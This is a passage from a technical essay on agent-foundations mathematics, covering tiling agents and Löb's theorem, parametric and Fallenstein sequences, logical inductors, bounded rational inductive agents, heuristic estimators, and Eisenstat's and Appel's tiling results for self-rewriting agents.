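However, the agent can rewrite itself only seven times in this way. Starting with a higher number allows more rewrites, but still only finitely many. Even a system that combines all the Tₙ only lets the agent choose the number its first successor starts from. Each successor can also prove less than the one before, although successors are usually meant to be more capable.

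### Replacing the countdown with a parameter

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's parametric approach lets every successor use the same system. The system contains a symbol κ, which stands for a whole number that no axiom specifies. In its basic form, the system is PA with an extra axiom for each sentence φ(κ):

**If κ > 0 and this system proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1) is true.**

Suppose the agent's goal is that nothing harmful happens in the next κ steps. It is considering a harmless action that leaves a successor with the same rule in charge from the next step on. As before, assume that the successor always finds an action it can approve. The agent can then argue:

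1. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove.
2. If κ is greater than 0, the first step is harmless.
3. The successor acts only on a proof that the κ steps from then on will be harmless.
4. By the extra axiom, at least κ − 1 of those steps will be harmless.
5. Together with the first step, that makes κ harmless steps.

The successor can use the same argument about its own successor, so the design tiles.

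We can show by induction that the system's theorems are true whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the extra axioms are true because their condition is false, so everything that follows from them is true too. If all the theorems are true when κ is n, the extra axioms are true when κ is n + 1, and therefore so are the theorems. So the agent's proof guarantees a million harmless steps as well as ten.

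According to a comment on the forum post *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, these agents never discover anything about κ, so a late successor cannot discover that κ was too small and stop building for that reason. For example, the agents cannot prove that κ is greater than 0, because that theorem would be false when κ is 0.

The approach limits which goals an agent can have. The argument requires a goal that becomes slightly easier to achieve when κ falls by one, such as "Nothing harmful happens in the next κ steps." "Somebody eventually presses the button" does not mention κ, so the agent can trust its successor's proof of it only if κ is greater than 0, which the agent cannot prove.

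### A sequence that never runs out

In 2013, Benja Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of systems in which each one proves that the next is consistent. To build such a sequence, let Tₙ now be PA plus the sentence "if the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent". If ZFC is consistent, no number encodes such a proof. Tₙ can check by calculation that n does not, and so proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

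It may seem that a sequence like this must contain a hidden contradiction, but it does not if ZFC is consistent:

1. Suppose some Tₙ were inconsistent. The contradiction would have a finite proof, and ZFC could verify it.
2. ZFC also proves that if some number m, equal to n or larger, encoded a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ would be consistent. The extra sentence in Tₘ would have a false condition, so Tₘ would add only a true sentence to PA and be consistent. That would make the extra sentence in Tₘ₋₁ true, and so on back to Tₙ.
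3. ZFC would therefore prove that no such m exists. It can check the finitely many numbers below n directly, so it would prove its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZFC would then be inconsistent.

An agent with Tₙ can approve a successor with Tₙ₊₁, and this can continue forever. But knowing that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent justifies trusting only some of the claims it proves. Suppose Tₙ₊₁ proves that an AI system will never destroy the world, in an environment that a program could simulate. If this were false, the world would end at some particular step. Tₙ₊₁ could verify that by calculation, and would then contradict itself. A proof that somebody will eventually press the button can't be checked this way, because no single step would show it to be false. Trusting only claims that a single step could disprove avoids the procrastination paradox, but it also excludes many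 ordinary goals.

Fallenstein and Soares recover some of these goals by discounting, which gives later steps less weight. If the weights have a finite sum, the agent can put an upper limit on the total value of everything after a given step. It can then state "this plan is at least as good as the default" as a claim about every finite stretch of time, which is the form the sequence can handle. Discounting also gives the agent a reason not to wait. If a press loses 10% of its value with every step, pressing now is worth 1 and pressing later at most 0.9.

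A comment in *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* questions whether anyone should want preferences that discount the future. With discounting, a flourishing civilisation that lasted long enough before dying out would be almost as good as one that lasted forever.

### Using Löb's theorem to build trust

Two FairBots use Löb's theorem to cooperate, and a chain of agents can sometimes use it to trust one another. The forum post *a simple model of the loebstacle* describes a sequence of agents that all use the same proof system, PA. Each agent can quit, explode, or continue, which passes control to the next agent. Ideally, they all continue. Each agent goes through a list of actions, each paired with a utility, and takes the first action that PA proves will yield at least that utility.

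Suppose every agent first looks for a proof that continuing yields the full value it would have if all later agents continued. If PA proves that all the agents continue, every search succeeds, so they all continue. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves that they all continue.

The result depends on the order in which the next agent searches for proofs. If it first looks for a proof that exploding leads to a good outcome, it will find none as long as Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent. But PA cannot prove its own consistency, so the current agent cannot prove that the next one will not explode. Programs have the same difficulty proving that an opponent will take its default action.

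### Reflection in a proof assistant

Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar tried to implement this kind of trust in software in *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015). They used HOL4, a proof assistant for higher-order logic. They built a model of the logic inside the logic, and wrote a tool that produces proofs of statements of the form "if φ is provable, then φ". To construct the model, they had to assume that a very large infinite set exists, which does not follow from HOL4's axioms. The system that proves these statements is therefore stronger than the system they describe, as T₁ is stronger than T₀.

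They also used an infinite series of such assumptions to implement model polymorphism, a relative of the parametric approach, for verifying programs that can replace themselves. This shows that a proof assistant can handle the reasoning about trust, but it does not provide a way to find a useful successor or to prove facts about the physical world.

### Changing the logic

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, looks for a way out in the logic of knowledge and belief. Löb's theorem holds for an agent's beliefs if the agent can form self-referential sentences and meets three conditions:

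- It believes everything the logic proves.
- It believes what follows from its beliefs.
- Whenever it believes something, it believes that it believes it. This is called positive introspection.

The standard logic of belief, KD45, meets all three conditions and adds that the agent never believes a contradiction. The agent then believes that it never believes a contradiction, so by Löb's theorem it believes one. Ahrenbach's two new logics keep the first two conditions, the ban on believing contradictions, and the usual axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. They drop positive introspection. They also drop negative introspection, the KD45 axiom that an agent who does not believe something believes that it does not, because it would bring positive introspection back.

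This prevents the derivation of Löb's theorem, but it does not make knowledge safe from self-reference. A short argument related to the knower paradox, which David Kaplan and Richard Montague published in 1960, still goes through. Let L be the sentence "the agent does not know L":

1. If the agent knew L, L would be true, so the agent would not know it. The agent therefore does not know L.
2. That is what L states, so the logic has proved L.
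3. The agent knows everything the logic proves, so it knows L, which contradicts line 1.

This particular argument does not use positive introspection, and it does not apply to belief, because a belief can be false. But the remedy would not help an agent that searches for proofs in PA anyway, since PA can verify any PA proof the agent finds.

The logician Sergei Artemov questions whether Gödel's theorem prevents a system from establishing its own consistency. He treats consistency as an infinite series of statements: "0 does not encode a proof of a contradiction", "1 does not", and so on. A selector proof combines a program that produces a proof of each statement with a single proof that the program always works. In *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024), he gives a selector proof of PA's consistency that can be carried out within PA. In *Provability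 of Consistency* (2026), he argues that this removes a perceived barrier to AI systems that verify themselves.

A selector proof can convey very little information. A program could check whether a given number encodes a proof of a contradiction in PA. If it does not, the record of the check is a proof of that fact. If it does, PA is inconsistent and proves every sentence, including the sentence that the number encodes no such proof. PA can prove that this program always works, and the same method would work for an inconsistent extension of PA. Artemov's argument is more informative because it relies on definitions of truth for formulas of limited complexity. *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (2026) describes a selector that also certifies the finite part of the theory that a given derivation uses.

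Even an informative selector proof does not supply line 3 of the agent's argument. PA can prove that each statement in the series is provable, but it cannot prove the single sentence "no number encodes a proof of a contradiction." The agent needs a general statement of this kind because it must approve its successor before it knows which proofs the successor will find.

### How realistic is the model?

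Yudkowsky and Herreshoff concede that their model is very far from a realistic AI. Their results do not carry over directly to agents that reason with probabilities, because new evidence can lower a probability but cannot invalidate a proof. They also leave open how an agent with limited computing power should choose its actions. Such an agent cannot find the best action, and accepting any action that achieves the goal is too weak a standard.

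One commenter on their announcement objected that there might be 10¹⁰ equally plausible models of a self-improving AI, so work on any one would probably be irrelevant. The announcement compares the problem to chess. Describing a method for perfect play with unlimited computing power is far from enough to build Deep Blue, but someone who could not do even that would have no hope of building a practical chess program.

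## Can an agent assign probabilities to outputs it has not computed?

A search for a proof of cooperation either succeeds within its budget or fails. Levine points out that an agent facing an unfamiliar program may need a degree of confidence about what the program will do before any proof is available. Probabilities are the usual way to express such confidence, but the standard rules of probability do not allow uncertainty about a program's output.

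One of those rules is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies it to the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7". If that sentence is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, because any implication with a true conclusion is true. Anyone who follows the rule and is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must then be certain of the digit too. The same goes for any true sentence of the form "this program outputs C".

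The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950. Later authors proposed applying the rule only once someone has proved the implication, but that doesn't determine which probability to assign before the proof.

The classic defence of the rules is a betting argument. Someone whose probabilities break them will accept a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that loses money whatever happens. The philosopher Ellery Eells objected in 1990 that this standard is implausibly strict, because a bookmaker can make a Dutch book just by knowing a logical fact that the other person doesn't. Garrabrant and colleagues keep the betting argument but limit the bookmakers to strategies that an efficient program could carry out.

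### The logical induction criterion

In a hypothetical market, people trade shares in sentences. A share in a sentence φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. On each day n, the market sets a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 for every sentence φ, and a price of 0.7 stands for a probability of 70%.

A slow deductive process keeps adding proved sentences to a list. On day n, for example, the list could contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic (PA) with a proof of at most n characters.

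A trader is a program that places an order each day at the market's prices. It is efficient if the time it takes to write the order for day n grows no faster than a polynomial in n. The order can depend on the prices, but only continuously, so a tiny change in price can't turn a large purchase into a large sale.

To value a trader's holdings on day n, consider every way of assigning "true" and "false" to sentences that is still consistent with the published list. Each assignment gives the holdings a value. Garrabrant and colleagues then define:

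**A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower limit but no upper limit. A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.**

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 20, the trader could have lost at most $10 before then. Afterwards, every share it holds is worth 50 cents more than it cost, and it can keep buying. Its gains have no limit, so the market is not a logical inductor.

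A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. If φ costs 20 cents and ψ costs 30 cents, ten shares of each cost $5 in total. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list, every remaining assignment makes at least one of φ and ψ true, so the twenty shares together are worth at least $10.

### How the algorithm sets its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists, and they describe one. On day n, their algorithm works as follows:

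1. It takes the first n programs from a list that contains every efficient trader.
2. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down a copy's order if the order could lose more than the copy has left.
3. It adds up all the orders, giving the k-th trader's copy with a budget of $b a weight of 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ.
4. It searches for prices at which this combined order gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

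For example, one trader might order 10(0.9 − p) shares of φ at price p, and another 30(0.5 − p), where a negative number means selling. If the traders have equal weights, their orders cancel at p = 0.6, where the first buys three shares from the second. If φ is later proved, the first trader gains $1.20 and the second loses the same amount. Traders that keep losing run out of money and stop influencing the prices.

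The search in the last step always succeeds because of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. The theorem applies to a rule that raises each price by the number of shares the combined order would buy, or lowers it by the number it would sell, while keeping it in the range from 0 to 1. Because the orders change continuously with the prices, this rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the combined order buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it cannot make a profit. The algorithm searches for fractions close enough to these prices.

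The daily limits of 2⁻ⁿ add up to $1, so the combined order never gains more than $1. If some efficient trader could exploit the market, a copy of it with a large enough budget would make the same unlimited gains. The combined order includes a fixed share of that copy's trades, and all the other copies together can lose at most $2. The combined order's gains would then also be unlimited, which contradicts the $1 limit.

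### What the prices predict

The main theorems concern a sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … A program must be able to write down φₙ in time polynomial in n, but checking whether φₙ is true may take far longer. The table gives the limit of Pₙ(φₙ), the price of φₙ on day n, assuming PA is consistent. The function f can be any computable function, however fast it grows.

| The sentence φₙ | Pₙ(φₙ) approaches |
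|---|---|
| Any sentence, if every φₙ is provable | 1 |
| Any sentence, if every φₙ is disprovable | 0 |
| "Program n halts", if all the programs halt | 1 |
| "Program n halts within f(n) steps", if none of them ever halts | 0 |
| "No proof in PA of at most f(n) symbols ends in a contradiction" | 1 |
| Sentences with no efficient pattern, of which a fraction p are true | p |
| "The price of this sentence on day n is less than p" | p |

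The first row means that market prices reflect a pattern before anyone can prove its instances. Suppose a program always cooperates, but proving that it cooperates in round n requires running it for 2ⁿ steps. If the price of "it cooperates in round n" kept falling below 0.99 on day n, a trader could buy a share whenever it did, wait for the proof, and make at least a cent per share. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy began to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's later unproved formulas after checking enough of the earlier ones.

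The theorem also covers predictions that a bounded proof search may fail to prove. For example, any proof that CupodTrollBot(k) cooperates with DupocBot(k) may need more than k symbols. But a proof exists for every k, so the probability assigned to this claim on day k approaches 1 as k grows.

Prices also reflect logical relationships between sentences whose truth is still unknown. If a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, then for large n, the prices on day n of the three possible outputs for input n add up to nearly 1. This holds even if nobody can prove in general that the program has only these three outputs, as long as it can be proved for each input separately.

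For programs that never halt, the market's probability that they run forever may never approach 1, because PA may be unable to prove it. But the market does learn to assign a low probability to their halting within any computable time limit. An agent deciding whether to keep running a simulation could use that estimate.

The last row of the table covers the contrarian, a program that computes the market's price on day n for the sentence "this program cooperates in round n" and cooperates only if the price is below 0.5. A confident price would be wrong, and a trader that could react to the exact price would always profit. But traders' bets must vary continuously with the price, so the market can settle extremely close to 0.5, where traders can't distinguish a price just above 0.5 from one just below. The market avoids the contradiction that rules out a general predictor because it makes no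 confident prediction about the contrarian.

A logical inductor can also estimate quantities, such as the payoff from a game. Let X be a quantity between 0 and 1. On day n, its expected value is

Eₙ(X) = (1/n) × the sum of Pₙ("X > i/n") for i = 0, 1, …, n − 1.

For a sequence of such quantities, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that Eₙ(Xₙ) − Eₙ(E_f(n)(Xₙ)) approaches 0, where f(n) is a later day that a program can compute in time polynomial in f(n). In the limit, today's estimate therefore matches today's expectation of the later estimate. If the price of "the opponent cooperates" were 0.6 today and its expected later price were 0.9, a trader could buy now and sell later, which would push today's price up.

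Roughly, conditional on the market later assigning a sentence a probability above 95%, its current probability for that sentence is at least about 95%. This holds even when the later estimate has not yet been computed. This form of self-trust is a starting point for agents that must rely on their own later choices.

### A program that cooperates a tenth of the time

Suppose an agent plays many rounds against a program that cooperates in round n if the 2ⁿ-th decimal digit of π is a 7, and defects otherwise. The agent's choices don't affect what the program does. In each round, the agent can stay out at no cost or pay $1 to join a project that returns $6 if the program cooperates.

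Assume that a tenth of these digits are 7s and that no efficient method picks out rounds in which 7s are more or less common. More precisely, if an efficient method gives each round a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to infinity, the weighted share of 7s must approach a tenth. This must hold even if the weights depend continuously on the market's prices.

The price of "the program cooperates in round n" on day n then approaches 0.1. If it stayed at 0.15, a trader could sell one share per round for 15 cents and pay out 10 cents on average. If it stayed at 0.05, a trader could buy one share per round and gain 5 cents on average. The agent profits from joining only if the probability of cooperation is above 1/6, so it stays out once the price is close to 0.1, because joining would lose 40 cents per round on average.

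If the program instead cooperated in every tenth round, it would cooperate just as often but in an obvious pattern. The price would approach 1 for those rounds and 0 for the others. The agent could then join only the rounds in which the program would cooperate, gaining $5 every ten rounds.

The theorem does not specify when the price gets close to 0.1. Even a statistician who compares only 10% with 15% needs many rounds to rule out luck. After 144 rounds, the trader that sells at 15 cents has gained $7.20 on average, with a standard deviation of $3.60. A logical inductor considers every efficient strategy, not just two frequencies, so it may take far longer.

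### Where the guarantees run out

No program can compute the waiting time in general. Suppose one could compute, for any sentence and any margin ε, a day after which the price would stay above 1 − ε if the sentence were provable. We could then decide whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof while checking the sentence's price against these bounds. If the sentence is provable, the search finds a proof. If it isn't, another of the theorems guarantees that its price approaches a limit below 1, so for some ε the price will be below 1 − ε after the computed day. This procedure would decide provability in PA, which no program can do.

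The early prices can be arbitrary. A market that set every price to 0 on day 23 would still be a logical inductor, because no trader can make unlimited gains from a finite number of bad days. An agent that must act on day 23 therefore has no guarantee that the prices are reasonable. Updateless agents, which choose actions using their earliest beliefs, would have to use these early prices as their prior.

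The algorithm would take an enormous amount of time to run. It finds each day's prices by going through lists of fractions and checking each list against every way of assigning truth values to the sentences involved. A hundred sentences have about 10³⁰ such assignments. Garrabrant and colleagues do not intend the algorithm for practical use. They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which is uncomputable but has inspired practical methods that combine the advice of many experts.

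*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory sets no upper bound on what a limited reasoner can do and gives no useful estimate of the computation a given task needs. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) concede in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that the mechanism by which the market updates its prices is "not very transparent".

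For an agent that has to choose, the most serious weakness is that its estimates can be unreliable for actions it rarely takes. Suppose the agent wants the probability that its opponent will cooperate if it takes action b. It divides the price of "I take b and the opponent cooperates" by the price of "I take b". If the second price is 0.001 and the first should be 0.0009, the answer should be 90%. If the first price is 0.0001 instead, the answer is 10%, although the error is less than a tenth of a cent per share.

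As the agent takes b less often, both prices approach 0. The theorems guarantee that the error in each price also approaches 0, but not that the ratio of the prices becomes correct. If the agent never takes b, every share in a sentence that begins "I take b and" is worthless, and no trader can profit from correcting the ratio, so the five-and-ten problem can return.

Mathematicians seem able to reason about what would follow from a false assumption. In 1993, before Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem was complete, they could say sensibly what would follow if the theorem were false. Garrabrant and colleagues think a logical inductor probably assigns reasonable probabilities to such consequences before the relevant proof appears, but they have no theorem that guarantees it. Their algorithm also has no way to select which questions to work on, so an agent can't direct it towards the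 one opponent it is about to meet.

### Testing promises of reward

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) starts from choices instead of sentences. In each round t, an agent picks one of a finite number of options and estimates its reward, then receives a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. The theory does not define rewards for the options the agent didn't pick, so the agent never needs a probability for an action it didn't take.

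The agent considers a collection of hypotheses, such as all those that a program can compute within a given time. In every round, each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is a bounded rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

- **No overestimation.** In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than the rewards it receives.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must test it by following its recommendation in some rounds. Add up the rewards in those tests and subtract the promises. At the times when the agent rejects the hypothesis, this total must fall towards minus infinity.

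So an agent can ignore a hypothesis's high promise only if that hypothesis has a record of such promises that proved too high. The first condition stops the agent from estimating 1 every time, which no hypothesis could exceed.

In one example, the agent chooses between a known amount xₜ and a bet that pays the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of π. One hypothesis recommends the known amount and promises xₜ. The known amount always pays this, so the agent's estimate of its reward must eventually be at least xₜ. Another hypothesis recommends the bet and promises slightly less than 1/2. If the digits look random to the agent, the bet pays more than this on average when the agent tests the hypothesis, so the estimate must also eventually be at least about 1/2. To avoid overestimating, the agent must earn about as much as the better option is worth. It must therefore take the bet when xₜ is below 1/2 and the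 known amount when xₜ is above 1/2, in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

The method also handles a choice in which one payoff depends on what the agent's own program chooses. Option a₀ always pays 1/2. Option a₁ pays 1 if the program chooses a₀ in this round, and otherwise 0. An agent that knew every logical fact would know which option it was going to choose and would then prefer the other, which is a contradiction.

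A bounded rational inductive agent learns to take a₀. The hypothesis "take a₀ and get 1/2" is always correct when tested, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least 1/2. Because the agent can't overestimate, it must get 1/2 on average, and it gets 0 whenever it takes a₁. The hypothesis "take a₁ and get 1" overestimates the reward by 1 in every test. The agent has to keep testing it, but the tests can take up a shrinking share of the rounds.

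When two such agents play each other, they can converge to any pattern of joint play that gives each at least what it could secure alone. Oesterheld and colleagues consider this a promising way to study cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. But because so many outcomes are possible, we cannot predict from the two conditions alone which one the agents will reach.

As with logical inductors, the guarantees hold only in the long run. The theory can't determine the odds at which to bet on a particular conjecture today, and Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory could. The agent also learns only which option gives the highest reward in the current round, without considering how its choice affects later rounds. Its tests have the same weakness as epsilon-exploration, since occasional trials may not show what a policy would lead to.

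### Reading a program's structure

Both methods learn from long sequences of similar cases. An agent that meets an unfamiliar program only once has no such sequence, but it may have the code. *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu, 2022) proposes estimating a program's behaviour from its structure. It starts from the observation that when people know nothing about how two quantities are related, they often treat them as independent and multiply their averages.

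For example, a circuit might take a random bit x and output "x and not x". Each half is true with probability 1/2, so an agent that treats the halves as independent estimates a 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 chance that the output is true. If the agent then notices that the halves can never both be true, it lowers its estimate to 0. The first estimate was a reasonable default, and the agent revised it by reasoning, without running the circuit.

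Partial relationships work in the same way. In "(x and y) or (x and z)", where x, y and z are independent random bits, each bracket is true with probability 1/4, so the default estimate that at least one is true is 1 − (3/4)² = 7/16. But both brackets contain x, so the expression is true only when x is true and at least one of y and z is true. The correct probability is therefore 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8.

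A heuristic estimator is a hypothetical algorithm that would estimate any formally defined quantity, such as a program's output, without having computed it. It takes the quantity Y and a list of arguments π₁, …, πₙ, and returns an estimate G(Y | π₁, …, πₙ). An argument can describe a relationship between two parts of a program, for example. It does not have to be a proof, and later arguments can overturn its effect on the estimate.

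It is difficult for an agent to accept good arguments without being misled by selectively presented ones. Suppose an agent estimates that 50 of 100 programs will cooperate, because it gives each a probability of 1/2. Someone then shows it 20 programs that do cooperate. If the agent still gives each of the other 80 a probability of 1/2, its estimate rises to 60, even if the true number is 50 and the person deliberately left out the programs that defect. Christiano, Neyman and Xu list several properties that a good estimator should have, and report that no known candidate has them all.

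A follow-up, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), argues that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. In the simplest form, this means that G(Y − G(Y | π) | π) should equal 0. The requirement resembles the theorem that a logical inductor's current expectations match what it expects its later expectations to be. That theorem follows from the trading criterion, whereas researchers are still trying to make heuristic estimators meet the requirement.

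In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested ways to estimate how often small language models produce outputs too rare to show up in ordinary random samples. One approach fits a probability distribution to the model's internal activity and extrapolates from it. A version of this approach treats two components of that activity as independent. The other approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that make the rare output more likely, then corrects the estimate for having favoured them. Both approaches gave better estimates than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling, which has to run the model on the inputs it finds, gave the best.

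## When does an agent prefer its own later choices to another program's?

In the limit, a logical inductor's current estimates match the estimates it expects to make later. An agent that can rewrite itself needs similar confidence in its later choices. At any step, it could hand control to another program, temporarily or permanently, and it will do so if it expects that program to choose better. Its design tiles only if it does not prefer to hand over control.

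### Trust over a fixed number of steps

Sam Eisenstat proved a limited tiling result for an agent that chooses its actions with a logical inductor. Alex Appel (Diffractor on the Alignment Forum) published the proof in 2018 with a list of nine obstacles to a more general result.

The agent takes action 0 or action 1 at each step, forever. A computable utility function gives every infinite sequence of actions a value between 0 and 1. The function is continuous, so the first t actions determine the utility to within a margin that shrinks towards 0 as t grows. At step t, the agent estimates the utility of each action, assuming that it will make all later choices itself. It takes the action with the higher estimate, or action 0 if the estimates are equal.

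Late actions hardly affect the utility, which could make any tiling result trivial. Suppose that taking action 1 at step t adds 2⁻ᵗ to the utility and taking action 0 adds nothing. All the choices from step 20 onwards are then worth less than two millionths, so the agent would lose almost nothing by handing them to any program at all. The proof therefore compares each option with the action the agent will really take, and magnifies the difference. If δ(t) is an upper limit on how much the remaining choices can matter, the rescaled value of an option is

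1/2 + (utility of the option − utility of the agent's actual action) / 2δ(t).

The agent's actual action always scores 1/2. In the example, δ(t) is 2¹⁻ᵗ, and taking action 0 by mistake at any step scores 1/4.

The proof also uses a slightly modified logical inductor that gives every trader a list of the agent's past actions. Without the list, an efficient trader might be unable to compute those actions, in which case it could not write down the sentence about the agent's utility or bet on it.

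The main assumption is that if the agent is going to take action 1, its estimates for two descriptions of that choice, "I act", which leaves the action open, and "I take action 1", approach each other as t grows. The same must hold for imagined pasts in which up to a fixed number c of its latest actions were different. There must also be an efficiently computable bound on how slowly the estimates converge.

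Under this assumption, Eisenstat's result is:

**For every efficient blind program B, the agent in the limit expects at least as much from choosing for itself as from letting B choose for the next c steps and then taking over again.**

A blind program's actions form a fixed sequence that the agent can compute in advance without looking at the world. For a single step, the proof goes as follows:

1. "I act" is worth as much as the particular action the agent will take, by the assumption.
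2. That action is worth at least as much as the one B would take, because the agent picks the action with the higher estimate.
3. Taking the action B would take is worth as much as "B acts". The agent can compute B's action efficiently, and a logical inductor's estimates of two provably equal quantities converge.

The agent therefore values "I choose from now on" at least as highly as "B acts once, then I choose".

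To extend this to two steps, the agent considers the moment after B has acted once. By the same three lines, its later self will value its own choice at least as highly as another action by B. A logical inductor's present estimates match its expectations of its later estimates, so the agent already values "B acts once, then I choose" at least as highly as "B acts twice, then I choose". The same argument can be repeated for each further step, up to c steps. The assumption has to cover imagined pasts because, after B has acted, the agent's history contains actions it might not have taken itself.

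Appel had not rigorously checked one step, which concerns how quickly two of the estimates converge.

### Why the proof fails for reactive policies

When the agent reasons about its later self, it has to replace "B acts" with the particular 0s and 1s that B would output. It can apply its rule for choosing between named actions only after making this replacement, which is easy if B just alternates between 0 and 1.

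Now suppose B takes action 1 if the room is cold and action 0 otherwise. To list B's actions for the next c steps, the agent would have to simulate the room, the heating and the weather outside. In general, simulating the environment would take far too much computation.

B's actions could also depend on the logical inductor's later prices. For example, B might take action 1 tomorrow if the price of a certain conjecture is above 50 cents. The agent can't know today what that price will be, so it can't list B's actions even if it understands B's code perfectly.

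These are reactive policies, and even a thermostat is one. The proof covers them only if the agent can work out beforehand everything they will do. Appel calls this a severe restriction that avoids almost all of the hard parts of tiling. The restriction also violates the Vingean principle, since the agent's trust depends on knowing the other program's particular actions in advance.

The proof treats the agent's own later choices similarly, replacing "I act" with a particular action. Appel doubts that a more general argument can work this way, because an agent should not have to spell out its future actions to trust them.

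### Other obstacles

The utility function in Eisenstat's result takes only actions as input, so the agent can always calculate what a different action would have earned. This solves the five-and-ten problem, because the agent can use the function to calculate that the $10 action pays $10. In Newcomb's problem, however, the calculation changes the agent's action but not the prediction. Taking both boxes then always looks $1,000 better, so the agent learns to take both. Causal decision theory, which judges an action only by its effects, also recommends this. Asymptotic decision theory instead evaluates whole ways of responding, so the prediction can vary with them.

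An agent could try to avoid the problem by estimating its utility conditional on taking a given sequence of actions, but this can be unreliable for long sequences because they are very improbable. If each of 20 actions has probability 1/2, the whole sequence has a probability of about one in a million, and a tiny error in the underlying estimates can ruin the result. A sequence that another program would choose but the agent normally would not may be far less probable still.

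The agent also gets no feedback on actions it never takes. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* illustrates this with the five-and-ten problem. The problem is worse for rewriting code, which an agent may do only once or never. Eisenstat's assumption partly hides this problem by requiring good estimates even for pasts in which the agent acted uncharacteristically.

Forgetting also limits how far ahead an agent can trust its own later estimates, to roughly the length of its memory. Suppose the agent remembers exactly what it did in the last ten steps, and represents everything earlier as "whatever I would have done". It considers letting B act for fifty steps. By the end, its later self will have forgotten the first forty and will assume that it chose those actions itself. Its estimate will therefore be about a history in which B acted for only the last ten steps, so the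 present agent cannot use it to judge a history in which B acted for all fifty.

Some environments penalize a particular agent design. Suppose an agent chooses between actions 0 and 1, and the environment simulates the agent's logical inductor, then gives a reward of 0 for the action the simulation takes and 1 for the other. The agent always gets a reward of 0, so it values "I act" at 0, but it can calculate each time that the other action would have given a reward of 1. In the limit, it takes each action about half the time, with no pattern it can detect, and values each at about 1/2.

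The estimates for "I act" and for the particular action then never converge, and Eisenstat's assumption fails. The agent also has a good reason to rewrite itself, because if the environment keeps simulating the old code, a successor that does the opposite gets 1 every time. Appel does not think a better proof could remove this obstacle, because in such an environment the agent does gain by changing its design.

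### The receding island

Eisenstat's result covers a fixed number of steps, c, and is difficult to extend to a number that grows with time. There are 2ᶜ possible recent pasts, and the estimates have to converge for every one of them. This eventually happens when c is fixed, but each increase in c adds more pasts, and the estimates for these may take longer and longer to converge.

Suppose, for example, the agent adds one condition a day, and the t-th condition doesn't approximately hold until day 2ᵗ. On day 1,000 the agent needs 1,000 conditions to hold, but only the first nine do. On day one million it needs a million to hold, but only the first 19 do.

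Appel compares this to swimming to a distant island that keeps receding. The swimmer would rather be on the island than on the shore, and is confident that anyone who kept swimming would reach the island. But the swimmer is not completely sure that they will always choose to keep swimming, rather than decide for some unknown reason to drown. Staying on the shore can then look better, even though swimming all the way would be best.

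Suppose that reaching the island is worth 1, staying ashore is worth 1/2 and drowning is worth 0. If the swimmer is 99% sure of carrying on through each hour, a 68-hour swim looks worthwhile, with about a 50.5% chance of arriving. At 69 hours the chance falls just below 50%, and the swimmer stays ashore. A small doubt about each step rules out any sufficiently long plan, even if the doubt is unfounded.

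### Copying the other program's next move

In a second post, *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* (2018), Appel drops the requirement that the agent foresee the other program's moves. It is enough that the agent's later self can compute each move in time to make that move itself. Appel calls this strategy-stealing. In combinatorial game theory, the term instead refers to a proof that the second player in certain symmetric games has no guaranteed win. In Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), it refers to the assumption that people with aligned AI can match any strategy unaligned AI uses to gain influence.

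In Appel's set-up, a program outputs two things each turn: an action, and the program that will decide on the next turn. A program that never rewrites itself just names itself. On turn n, the agent considers a limited set of possible successors and chooses the action x and successor π with the highest value of

Eₙ(utility of taking x and then leaving the choices to π | the agent takes x).

An agent that chooses like this is an expected utility maximiser. It tiles if it always chooses a successor that is a maximiser of the same kind. Before each choice, it works out what the previous program did and runs every rival it was considering on the previous turn. It then adds those rivals' chosen successors to its own options.

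The argument needs four assumptions:

1. The expected utility of "I act" equals that of the particular action the agent will take.
2. The environment is fair. Learning that the agent takes an action must not change the expected utility of another program taking that action and naming a given successor.
3. Strategy-stealing works. By the time the later self has to act, it has computed the rival's move, and it can choose the successor the rival would have chosen.
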